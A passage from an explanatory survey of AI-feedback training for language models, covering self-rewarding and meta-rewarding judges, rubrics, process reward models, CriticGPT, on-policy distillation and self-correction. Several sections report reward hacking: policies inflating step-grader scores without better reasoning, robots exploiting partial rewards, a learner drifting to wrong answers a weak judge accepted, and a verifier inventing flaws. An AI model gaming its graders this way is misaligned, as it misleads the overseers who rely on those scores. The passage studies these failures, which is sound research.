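| Rounds of AI feedback | Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding baseline, Llama-3.1-8B | Self-rewarding with length control, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Meta-rewarding, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
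|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 29.8 | 33.3 |
| 3 | – | 17.1 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| 4 | – | 19.7 | 35.4 | 39.5 |

Self-rewarding had nearly stopped improving the model by the fourth round, while meta-rewarding still added about two points. On Arena-Hard, self-rewarding finished at 27.3% and meta-rewarding at 29.1%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

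It is less clear that a better judge produced this advantage, since the judge may not have improved much. After one round of training, the meta-judge chose whichever judgment gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one shown first 88% of the time, up from 48%. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and say that position bias hindered further improvement. By the fourth round, on pairs that each model had picked from a set of answers, the judges trained with and without a meta-judge agreed with GPT-4 about equally often, 64.5% and 64.4% of the time. On pairs that GPT-4 had picked, the judge trained with a meta-judge did better, at 57.4% against 53.0%.

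### Judges that reason, and rubrics

A judge can write an analysis before it gives a score, as Yuan and colleagues' judge did. Lee and colleagues found that this consistently brought AI labels closer to human ones. Writing the analysis takes more computation, since the judge may have to produce a paragraph for every answer. Reasoning can also make a judge too confident, as the extreme labels in Constitutional AI show.

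Developers can train a judge's reasoning when they know which answer people prefer. Even for an essay, whose quality can't be checked, they can check whether the judge's verdict matches the recorded preference. Yuan and colleagues built their judging examples this way. A model wrote analyses and scores, and they kept those whose scores ranked the answers as people had. This applies STaR to judging, and lucky guesses can easily pass the check, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time.

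GRPO can use the same check as its reward. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) instead trains a judge by first fine-tuning it to write in the style of a judge and then using DPO to improve its verdicts. The paper claims the best results at the time on RewardBench, a standard test of judging, and good results when the judge supplied rewards for training another model. The second result is more relevant here because a judge can do well on a fixed set of answers and still be misled by answers that a policy learns to write.

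A rubric makes the judge's task more specific by splitting quality into separate items. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book with the same main title as the statistical review, describes rubric rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to fields without verifiable answers. In a simple version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each item, $c_i = 1$ or $0$, and a program combines the results using weights $w_i$:

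$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For a question from someone with sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency help, 3 for warning against driving to hospital and 2 for asking about other symptoms. An answer that meets the first two items scores 0.8 out of 1, and one that meets only the last two scores 0.5 even though it misses the one essential item. A sensible rubric would therefore give zero to any answer that fails the first item.

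Yuan and colleagues' judging prompt was a general rubric of this kind, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Before any training on judging examples, the model using this prompt agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. With a prompt that asked it to place each answer in one of five quality categories, the same model agreed on only 26.6%. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because the categories produced many ties, which can't match a human ranking. The difference is large for a change in wording, though the comparison involves only two prompts.

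None of those five items explicitly covers whether the answer is true, which may partly explain the weak results in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly there, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

Rubrics are now part of large-scale training, for example in DeepSeek-V4's judge. Researchers also use the approach for evaluation. Chen, Wang and Qu describe BinEval, which breaks an assessment into parts instead of giving one overall verdict. Splitting a judgment helps most when the errors on different items are unrelated. If a judge gets each of ten equally weighted items wrong 10% of the time, independently, the total score on a scale from 0 to 1 is typically off by about 0.1 or less. If it gets several items wrong because the answer sounds authoritative, the errors add up, and the total may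 be no better than a single overall score.

### Writing the reward as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the reward code for simulated robots, because such code is hard to get right. A robot rewarded only for success gets no useful feedback until it first succeeds. Engineers therefore add partial rewards for progress, but robots often find unintended ways to collect them.

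GPT-4 reads the task description and the code that defines the simulated environment, then writes 16 reward programs. For each program that runs, the system trains a control policy and measures how well it does the actual task. The system then shows GPT-4 the best program with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. If one part stayed flat, for example, the policy probably learned nothing from it. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised programs, and the cycle repeats for five rounds in total. Each task gets five separate searches, for a total of up to 400 training runs.

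In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object. An early program added the distance between fingertips and object to the reward, so the hand earned more by staying away. A revised version used $e^{-10d}$ for a distance $d$, which gives 0.61 at a distance of 0.05 and only 0.05 at 0.3. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and combined the parts as

$$r = 0.5\,r_{\text{rotation}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{distance}} - 0.2\,r_{\text{speed penalty}}$$

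Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report in the abstract that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, by an average of 52% on a normalised scale. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. That total of 24 out of 29 is also 83%, so the figure in the abstract seems to include ties. The training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage, but Eureka could try hundreds of programs and keep the best, and the researchers didn't give human engineers the same number of tries.

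Eureka selects among GPT-4's reward programs using a separate measure of success that people wrote. If the task is to turn an object, a program that rewards staying away from the object loses to one that gets it turned. Self-rewarding models have no such measure, so errors in their judgments directly affect the next round of training.

### Biases and what reduces them

Lee and colleagues found that the order of two answers affects which one the judge prefers, especially with smaller judges. They had the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to whichever answer comes first. Each answer then gets 0.7 in one order and 0.3 in the other, so both average 0.5, showing no preference. The meta-rewarding researchers also reversed the order and gave less weight to wins in the favoured position, but position bias still limited their meta-judge.

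A judge's preference for longer answers is harder to correct. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average answer length grew from 1,092 to 2,552 over the two rounds of self-rewarding, which they acknowledge may have contributed to the higher win rates. People in a small blind evaluation also preferred the later models, but they may favour longer answers too.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with nearly the same score as equal and takes the shortest as the winner. If scores run from 2.8 to 4.8 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, every answer above 4.6 qualifies. For the loser, the rule takes the longest of the lowest-scoring answers. The researchers tested several tolerances in the fourth round of their self-rewarding baseline:

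| Tolerance | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 10% | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 30% | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

A larger tolerance made answers shorter and slightly raised the length-adjusted win rate, but it lowered the unadjusted win rate by four points. This drop suggests that the benchmark's judge has the same bias as the judge used in training. Simply discarding answers longer than 2,500 characters lowered both win rates.

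Chen, Zhu and Zheng add self-enhancement, the tendency of judges to favour their own outputs, to the list. This bias matters less when a model compares two of its own answers, because a bonus that applies equally to both cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The judge may still favour the answer most typical of its style. The bias matters more when answers come from different models, or when the same family of judges both guides training and grades the final test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that new test questions don't make such a test independent, because the graders may share the same errors. They cite a self-play study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs while their accuracy, measured against hidden answers, stayed the same.

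*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes averaging several judgments, which reduces random variation but not consistent bias. The meta-rewarding researchers averaged 11 judgments per answer and found no benefit from using more. Replacing self-judging with a stronger judge can help. When Wang and colleagues used AutoJ-13B, a separate judging model, both their own method and ordinary self-rewarding improved, while the smaller AutoJ-6B did about as well as self-judging. But a large outside judge can also do worse than the model itself. After one round of meta-rewarding, using Starling-RM-34B, a reward model more than four times the size of the policy, led to a length-adjusted win rate of 24.6%, compared with 27.9% using the model's own judgments, perhaps because Starling-RM-34B favoured long answers.

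A small set of human labels can also correct a large set of AI labels, and the statistical review cites theoretical guarantees for this approach. Suppose people are evenly split between long and short answers of equal quality, but an AI judge gives the long answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the judge's length bias is then $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If the judge gives a longer answer a probability of 0.8 in another comparison, the score difference is 1.39. Subtracting 0.85 leaves 0.54, or a corrected probability of 0.63. The correction works only for biases that people have measured, and it needs new human labels if the policy's answers change enough for the judge to make different mistakes.

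## Written critiques and step-by-step grading by AI

A single score for a long answer carries little information. If a model gets a zero on a ten-step proof, the score shows that something is wrong but not where. A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit. Identifying the first wrong step, or finding that there is none, has eleven possible results, so it can carry up to $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student model that answers 21 to an arithmetic problem. The score shows that 21 is wrong, but not whether the model got the order of operations wrong or made an arithmetic error.

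A single score can also reward bad reasoning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that feedback on each step can correct a model's mistakes along the way even when its final answer is right.

### Grading each step

A process reward model estimates how likely each step of a solution is to be correct, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the finished solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained both kinds. For the process model, people labelled the steps of 75,000 solutions, which became the PRM800K dataset. The researchers ended the labels at the first wrong step, which made the two kinds of model easier to compare and kept the labelling effort close to that of judging a whole solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same rule because it can be unclear what "correct" means for a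 step that comes after a mistake.

Lightman and colleagues had a fixed model write many solutions to each problem and let each grader pick one. The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On a set of more than 200 recent exam questions, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%. The two graders were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison with small models, using the large process model in place of human labellers. The graders trained on step labels again did better, at every amount of data.

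Having people label each step of a solution is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) generates the labels automatically. A model called the completer takes the solution up to a given step and finishes it several times, and a program checks each final answer against the known one. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one completion does, and 0 otherwise.

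Suppose a car travels at 60 km/h for two hours and then at 40 km/h for three, and the question asks for its average speed. The right answer is 240 km divided by 5 hours, or 48 km/h. Eight completions from each step of a wrong solution might give these labels:

| Step | Right completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The first part covers 120 km | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. The second part covers 120 km | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
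| 3. The average speed is the average of 60 and 40 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. The answer is 50 km/h | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label collapses at step 3, where the mistake is. One completion noticed the mistake and recovered, so the hard label passes step 3 and puts the error one step too late. If the completer recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, a hard label based on eight completions passes the wrong step 57% of the time, and one based on sixteen passes it 81% of the time. More completions therefore make soft labels more accurate but hard labels more lenient. (*Math-Shepherd* used hard labels anyway, because they fit the usual training software for language models.)

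The labels also depend on which model completes the solutions, as *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) notes. If the completer solves a problem only 10% of the time, a correct step in it gets a hard label of 0 in 43% of cases. The count mixes up whether a step is correct with the chance of still reaching the answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) therefore uses a strong model to label correctness and completions to estimate the chance of success. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes another variant, which adds a reward for progress between steps. With the numbers above, step 3 would lose 0.75.

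Reinforcement learning with step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set. Training with an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so about three-fifths of the gain on each didn't need step grades. Labelling the steps also took a lot of computation. Shao and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with eight completions per step, which would be about 21 million completions if each solution had six steps.

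A process reward model is still a model judge, and a policy can learn to exploit it. *VeriGate* (2026) cites cases in which policies trained directly on step scores raised those scores without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection and describes newer work that trains step graders with formal verification tools instead of human labels. These tools work only on steps that a program can check. Often nobody can say whether a single action by an agent was correct, so its value has to be estimated from how the task turns out.

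### Critics that write comments

A step grade locates a mistake but doesn't explain it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to do both. It reads a question and an answer, usually code, then quotes lines from the answer and comments on them. OpenAI built it to help the people who rate answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

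Training a model to critique code requires knowing which critiques are good, which is hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. So contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and could easily see which had found the bug. A reward model learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

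On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years of Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. However, they wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the library the code used.

The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one. The system generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest reward score plus a bonus for each passage it quotes. Developers can raise the bonus to get more thorough critiques, but they will also get more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance is best for training. It probably depends on how common bugs are. For example, if 10% of programs have a serious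 bug, and a critic flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest, only 31% of its warnings are right.

People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims, mainly because they deleted some of its comments. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases, compared with 6% of answers first rated flawless when the second rater saw no critique. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique can lower a rating even if it is wrong. The researchers assumed that better ratings would produce a better assistant, but they did not test this by training one on the corrected ratings.

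### A model that checks its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI critic's verdict on a mathematical proof as a reward, whereas CriticGPT's comments went to people. The researchers first had experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the critic, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict its score, with a reward of $1-|s'-s|$ for predicting $s'$ when the experts gave $s$.

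This reward lets a verifier give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it lists. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. But the researchers measured that quality with the same meta-verifier they had used to compute the reward.

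The proof writer learned next. Its output is a proof followed by its own review of the proof, and its reward, for correctly formatted output, is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the writer gives itself and $m$ is the quality of its review. A writer that produces a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0. If it instead admits that the proof fails and explains why, it gets up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate review gets 1. Honesty about a failure pays something, but fixing the proof pays four times as much.

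As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find. The researchers had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check the flaws it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling. Repetition helps with flaws that the verifier sometimes finds, but not with types of error it can't recognise at all. If one analysis finds a flaw 2% of the time, 64 independent analyses find it at least once 73% of the time.

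In the final test, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, so these results are much stronger evidence than the verifier's own scores.

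### Scoring every token

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher's probabilities grade text that the student wrote, is more fine-grained still, because every token gets a grade. With $p$ for the student's probabilities and $q$ for the teacher's, training lowers the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence at each position:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Ordinary distillation weights each possible word by the teacher's probability, while this formula weights it by the student's. The earlier teacher gives 0.7 to "rises" and 0.3 to "grows". A student that always writes "rises" has a divergence of only $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$, but its loss in ordinary distillation would be infinite because it never writes "grows". *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that the formula penalizes the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, but not for leaving out some of the things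 the teacher would write.

The full sum takes a lot of memory, as soft labels do, so *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the 16 tokens that the student finds most likely. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most widely used version looks only at the token $y_t$ that the student wrote and gives it the reward

$$r_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$$

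If the student wrote "divide" with a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the reward is 0.69. If it wrote "add" with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the reward is −3.91. The rewards work like the advantages in GRPO, except that each token gets its own reward.

This version is clearly feedback. The student receives a number for the token it chose but isn't told which token would have been better. A different teacher would give the same text different numbers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) says that the student determines where supervision is applied and the teacher supplies the probabilities there. The full-vocabulary version was harder to classify earlier because it also shows the student the alternative tokens.

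Because the student writes the text, it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which a teacher's worked examples may never contain. The idea dates from 2023, when *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* reported students that beat a teacher of the same size on GSM8K, though the teacher scored only 20.5%.

Interest in on-policy distillation grew after Thinking Machines Lab's work in 2025. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024 and that the method matched reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computation. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post on later research, reports that the method reduces computation by a factor of 50 to 100. The figures presumably come from different comparisons.

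LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in which the student learned the teacher's shorter style of reasoning and kept its performance, even though training included no reward for solving tasks. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several teachers, in which each question goes to a teacher specialised in its subject.

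However, the teacher's probability doesn't measure correctness. A correct but unusual step gets a low reward, and a mistake the teacher would also make gets a high one. The teacher's probabilities may also be poor guidance once the student has produced text that the teacher would never write, and the same blog post reports that the single-token version is brittle on long tasks. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, consider it still unclear when the signal helps or harms. The software that LMSYS describes can combine the teacher's scores with an ordinary task reward, which at least lets a verifier penalize wrong answers that the teacher rates as likely.

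### Whether a model can correct itself

All these methods train a person or a model to give feedback. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) instead had an ordinary model write an answer, criticise it and revise it for up to four rounds, without any extra training. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. In dialogue, GPT-4's share of wins in comparisons rose from 25.4% to 74.6%.

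Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Similarly, *DeepInstructor* (2026) found that detailed critiques of research ideas helped more than a bare request to improve them. The critiques also helped a stronger model more than a weaker one.

In mathematics, Self-Refine gained at most 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases.

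Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that reasoning often got worse. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two. A little algebra shows why this happens easily. If a model starts with accuracy $a$, spoils a fraction $b$ of its right answers and repairs a fraction $c$ of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

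$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

Revising answers raises a model's accuracy only if $c/b > a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy before revision, $b$ is the share of right answers it makes wrong, and $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects. At $a = 0.955$, $c/b$ has to exceed about 21. A model that makes 1% of its right answers wrong must therefore correct more than 21% of its wrong ones to improve. If it makes 5% of its right answers wrong, even correcting all the wrong ones wouldn't be enough.

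Huang and colleagues traced earlier reports of success to three flaws in the experiments. Some experiments, including Reflexion's, used the known answer to decide when to stop, which makes $b$ zero. Debates between copies of a model used more responses than the baseline. When both methods used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%. Some experiments also left instructions out of the first prompt but included them in the feedback prompt. On a Self-Refine task that requires writing a sentence with many given words, a clearer first prompt scored 81.8% in one call, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

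Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, gave the critic outside information. The model searches Google to check facts, or runs its program to check a calculation, and then revises its answer. The table gives both sets of results in percent.

| Test and model | First answer | After unaided revision | After revision with outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-4 (Huang and colleagues) | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 (known answers) |
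| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 (Huang and colleagues) | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 (known answers) |
| AmbigNQ factual questions, ChatGPT (Gou and colleagues) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 (search) |
| HotpotQA factual questions, ChatGPT (Gou and colleagues) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 (search) |
| GSM8K with programs, ChatGPT (Gou and colleagues) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 (running code) |
| GSM8K with programs, text-davinci-003 (Gou and colleagues) | 70.1 | 68.3 | 72.2 (running code) |

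Search clearly helped with factual questions, where the model may not know the answer. The evidence for tools in mathematics is weaker. ChatGPT gained 5.7 points when it could run code and 4.5 points when it couldn't. The gain without code execution seems to conflict with the claim that unaided correction fails, but Gou and colleagues had the model write programs and used different prompts, so the two GSM8K experiments don't directly contradict each other. Running code exposes crashes, but it can miss errors in a program that runs normally and calculates the wrong quantity.

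These experiments used models from 2023 that had not been trained to correct themselves. In their 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues report that nearly all new systems base their critiques on an outside signal, such as running code or retrieving documents. Revision without such a signal still helps somewhat when the model can compare its draft with explicit requirements. In literary translation, it mainly improves fluency and style, and has less effect on accuracy.

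Reasoning models have become better at reviewing their own work, mostly through training. Before *DeepSeekMath-V2* rewarded accurate self-review, its proof writer tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws, much as Huang and colleagues would have predicted. After that training, the writer improved its proofs by reviewing and revising them over up to eight attempts. It had no outside help at that stage, though its training had relied on the experts' scores. Shao and colleagues measured the improvement with the same verifier used to train the writer, so its size is uncertain, but the experts' competition marks suggest that the reviews found real errors.

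## Whether an AI's feedback can teach what it does not already know

DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer learned to review its own work, but its training began with scores from human experts. Many methods try to do without such scores and rely on a model's feedback alone. A sceptic can argue that this must reach a limit:

1. The training signal comes from a model.
2. A model's output holds nothing beyond what is in its weights and inputs.
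3. So a learner trained on that signal alone can't exceed what the model already contained.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this worry to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $T$ be the right answers to some questions and $\theta$ a model's weights. A training program computes new weights $\theta'$ from $\theta$ and from text the model generated, so $\theta'$ depends on $T$ only through $\theta$. Then

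$$I(T;\theta') \le I(T;\theta)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The theorem is sound, so the dispute is over whether it describes real training and whether "contained" means the same as "able to use".

### Signals from outside the model

Much of what trains AI systems comes at least partly from outside a model. When a program compares an answer with a known one, the result depends on the known answer, which the model may not have had. An agent also learns something new when a website rejects a badly formatted date. With this outside information, the theorem no longer limits the learner to what its weights held at the start.

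These signals can carry little information, though. The right-or-wrong marks on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, at one bit each, came to at most about 0.66 megabytes, while the network has hundreds of billions of weights. Perhaps the marks mostly selected among abilities the network already had from pretraining, although a few bits can matter a great deal if they show which of two strategies works.

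It is less obvious whether running code can teach a model something new. In Absolute Zero, executing a proposed program reliably carries out a calculation that the model might get wrong. But it gives the model no information about the wider world, because the output follows entirely from the program and the rules of Python.

### Containing an answer and being able to give it

Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to use information. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so by this measure anyone who knows the rules already has all the information needed for perfect play. AlphaZero still had to play a vast number of games to learn to play well.

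Language models show a similar difference. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gave school mathematics problems to Qwen3-4B. In a format that suppressed its reasoning, the model got 21% right. When it acted as a judge and had to solve the problems itself, it got 93% right with the same weights. Such a model could in principle teach itself by working slowly and then training on the results. This would not violate the theorem, because the model could already work out the answers. The sceptic's conclusion holds for the information the model has, but its performance can still improve.

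### Whether checking is easier than answering

A model can also improve if it recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this ability with the generation-verification gap. If $J(f)$ is the average accuracy of a generator $f$, and $f_g$ is the same generator after a verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted its answers, then

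$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and when it checks its own answers, it passes 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 32 right and 18 wrong ones pass, so 64% of the passing answers are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. If the check passed right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero, no matter how confident its verdicts sounded.

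Song and colleagues had pretrained models write 128 answers per question and check each one. The ranges below cover different ways of checking.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | −0.05 to 0.79 |
| Trivia questions | Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | −0.05 to 0.28 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-2 7B | – | 1.97 to 4.66 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-2 72B | – | 2.08 to 2.51 |
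| Sudoku, four by four | Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| Sudoku, four by four | Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 16.99 |

A task that is easy to check in theory may still be hard for a particular model to check. Anyone can check a completed sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, but only the largest models benefited from this method on sudoku. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematical solutions but not sudoku grids.

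*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the argument that a model cannot verify trivia it never learned. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. GPT 5.4 showed a similar gap on real facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right 50% of the time, but when shown possible scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

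If GPT 5.4 could reject its own wrong scores just as well, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. It probably can't, because it finds the wrong scores it produces plausible. Davidson and colleagues saw this weakness with music charts. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent. Models often recognise facts they can't recall, but Song and colleagues tested them on their own mistakes, which are harder to catch. The studies also used different models and questions, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

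Song and colleagues found that when a model trains on its own filtered answers, the gap falls almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion weights. The models became more likely to find a right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to find at least one in many attempts. They had become more consistent but had lost rare correct answers on some questions, which is close to what the sceptic would predict.

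### Making good answers common

Huang and colleagues call this kind of improvement sharpening, which means moving a model's probability towards the answers it scores highest. They study the simplest score, the log-probability that the original model assigns to a complete answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* uses the same score as its reward.

A model that picks the likeliest word at each step can miss its most probable answer. Suppose it starts an answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it has four equally likely ways to finish, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.15. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36, but the model misses it by starting with A. Sampling many answers and comparing their probabilities would find it, and training on the most probable answers would let the model give it directly. Once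 an answer has a probability above one half, picking the likeliest word at each step always finds it.

Formally, a model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if, on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of questions $x$, it gives the original model's likeliest answer $y^*(x)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The cost depends on how often the original model already produces that answer, which Huang and colleagues measure by

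$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

If the likeliest answer has a probability of 0.5 on half the questions and 0.001 on the rest, $C$ is 501, almost entirely because of the harder half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{C\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,(1+\log(C/\epsilon))}$$

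samples, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the learner has to choose among. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can need fewer, but only under further assumptions about the models.

None of this shows that the most likely answer is right. Huang and colleagues treat that as an empirical question. In their tests with seven models on six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers was often more accurate than picking the most likely word at each step. Where the most likely answer is wrong, sharpening makes the error more common.

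Sharpening can also look like learning. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen models on school mathematics, with another model's verdicts as the reward. After 50 steps with one judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy had risen by 23 points when its answers were sampled randomly, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when it always picked the most likely word. Training had mostly shifted the samples towards answers the model already favoured.

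### A stronger learner with a weaker teacher

The sceptic's conclusion also treats the learner as if it knew nothing except what the signal conveys. If the learner is a different and more capable model, it may need the teacher only to indicate what the task is. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI tested this idea, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and measured

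$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on true labels, then training on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, with the help of a loss term that let it keep its own confident answers. It recovered much less of its full ability when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. The language-task result shows that a student model can outperform its teacher. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because GPT-4 already had knowledge from pretraining.

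Teaching a student model more than its teacher knows works best when the teacher's errors are hard to learn. A student can't easily reproduce random mistakes, so it tends to learn the rule behind the correct labels. If the teacher always accepts the same kind of bad argument, the student can learn to accept it too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng accordingly describe the benefit as conditional.

Later experiments with weak checkers are less encouraging. Song and colleagues found that a checker helps less as the model it checks gets stronger, and that a small model checking a larger one doesn't always help. Wang paired a 1.5-billion-weight learner with a 0.6-billion-weight judge that solved the problems about as well. By the end of training, the judge accepted 99% of wrong answers, and the learner's accuracy had fallen from 61% to about 47%. In OpenAI's experiments, the weak model labelled a fixed set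 of examples, while Wang's learner kept writing new answers, so training could steer it toward mistakes the judge would accept.

### When the score rises and quality doesn't

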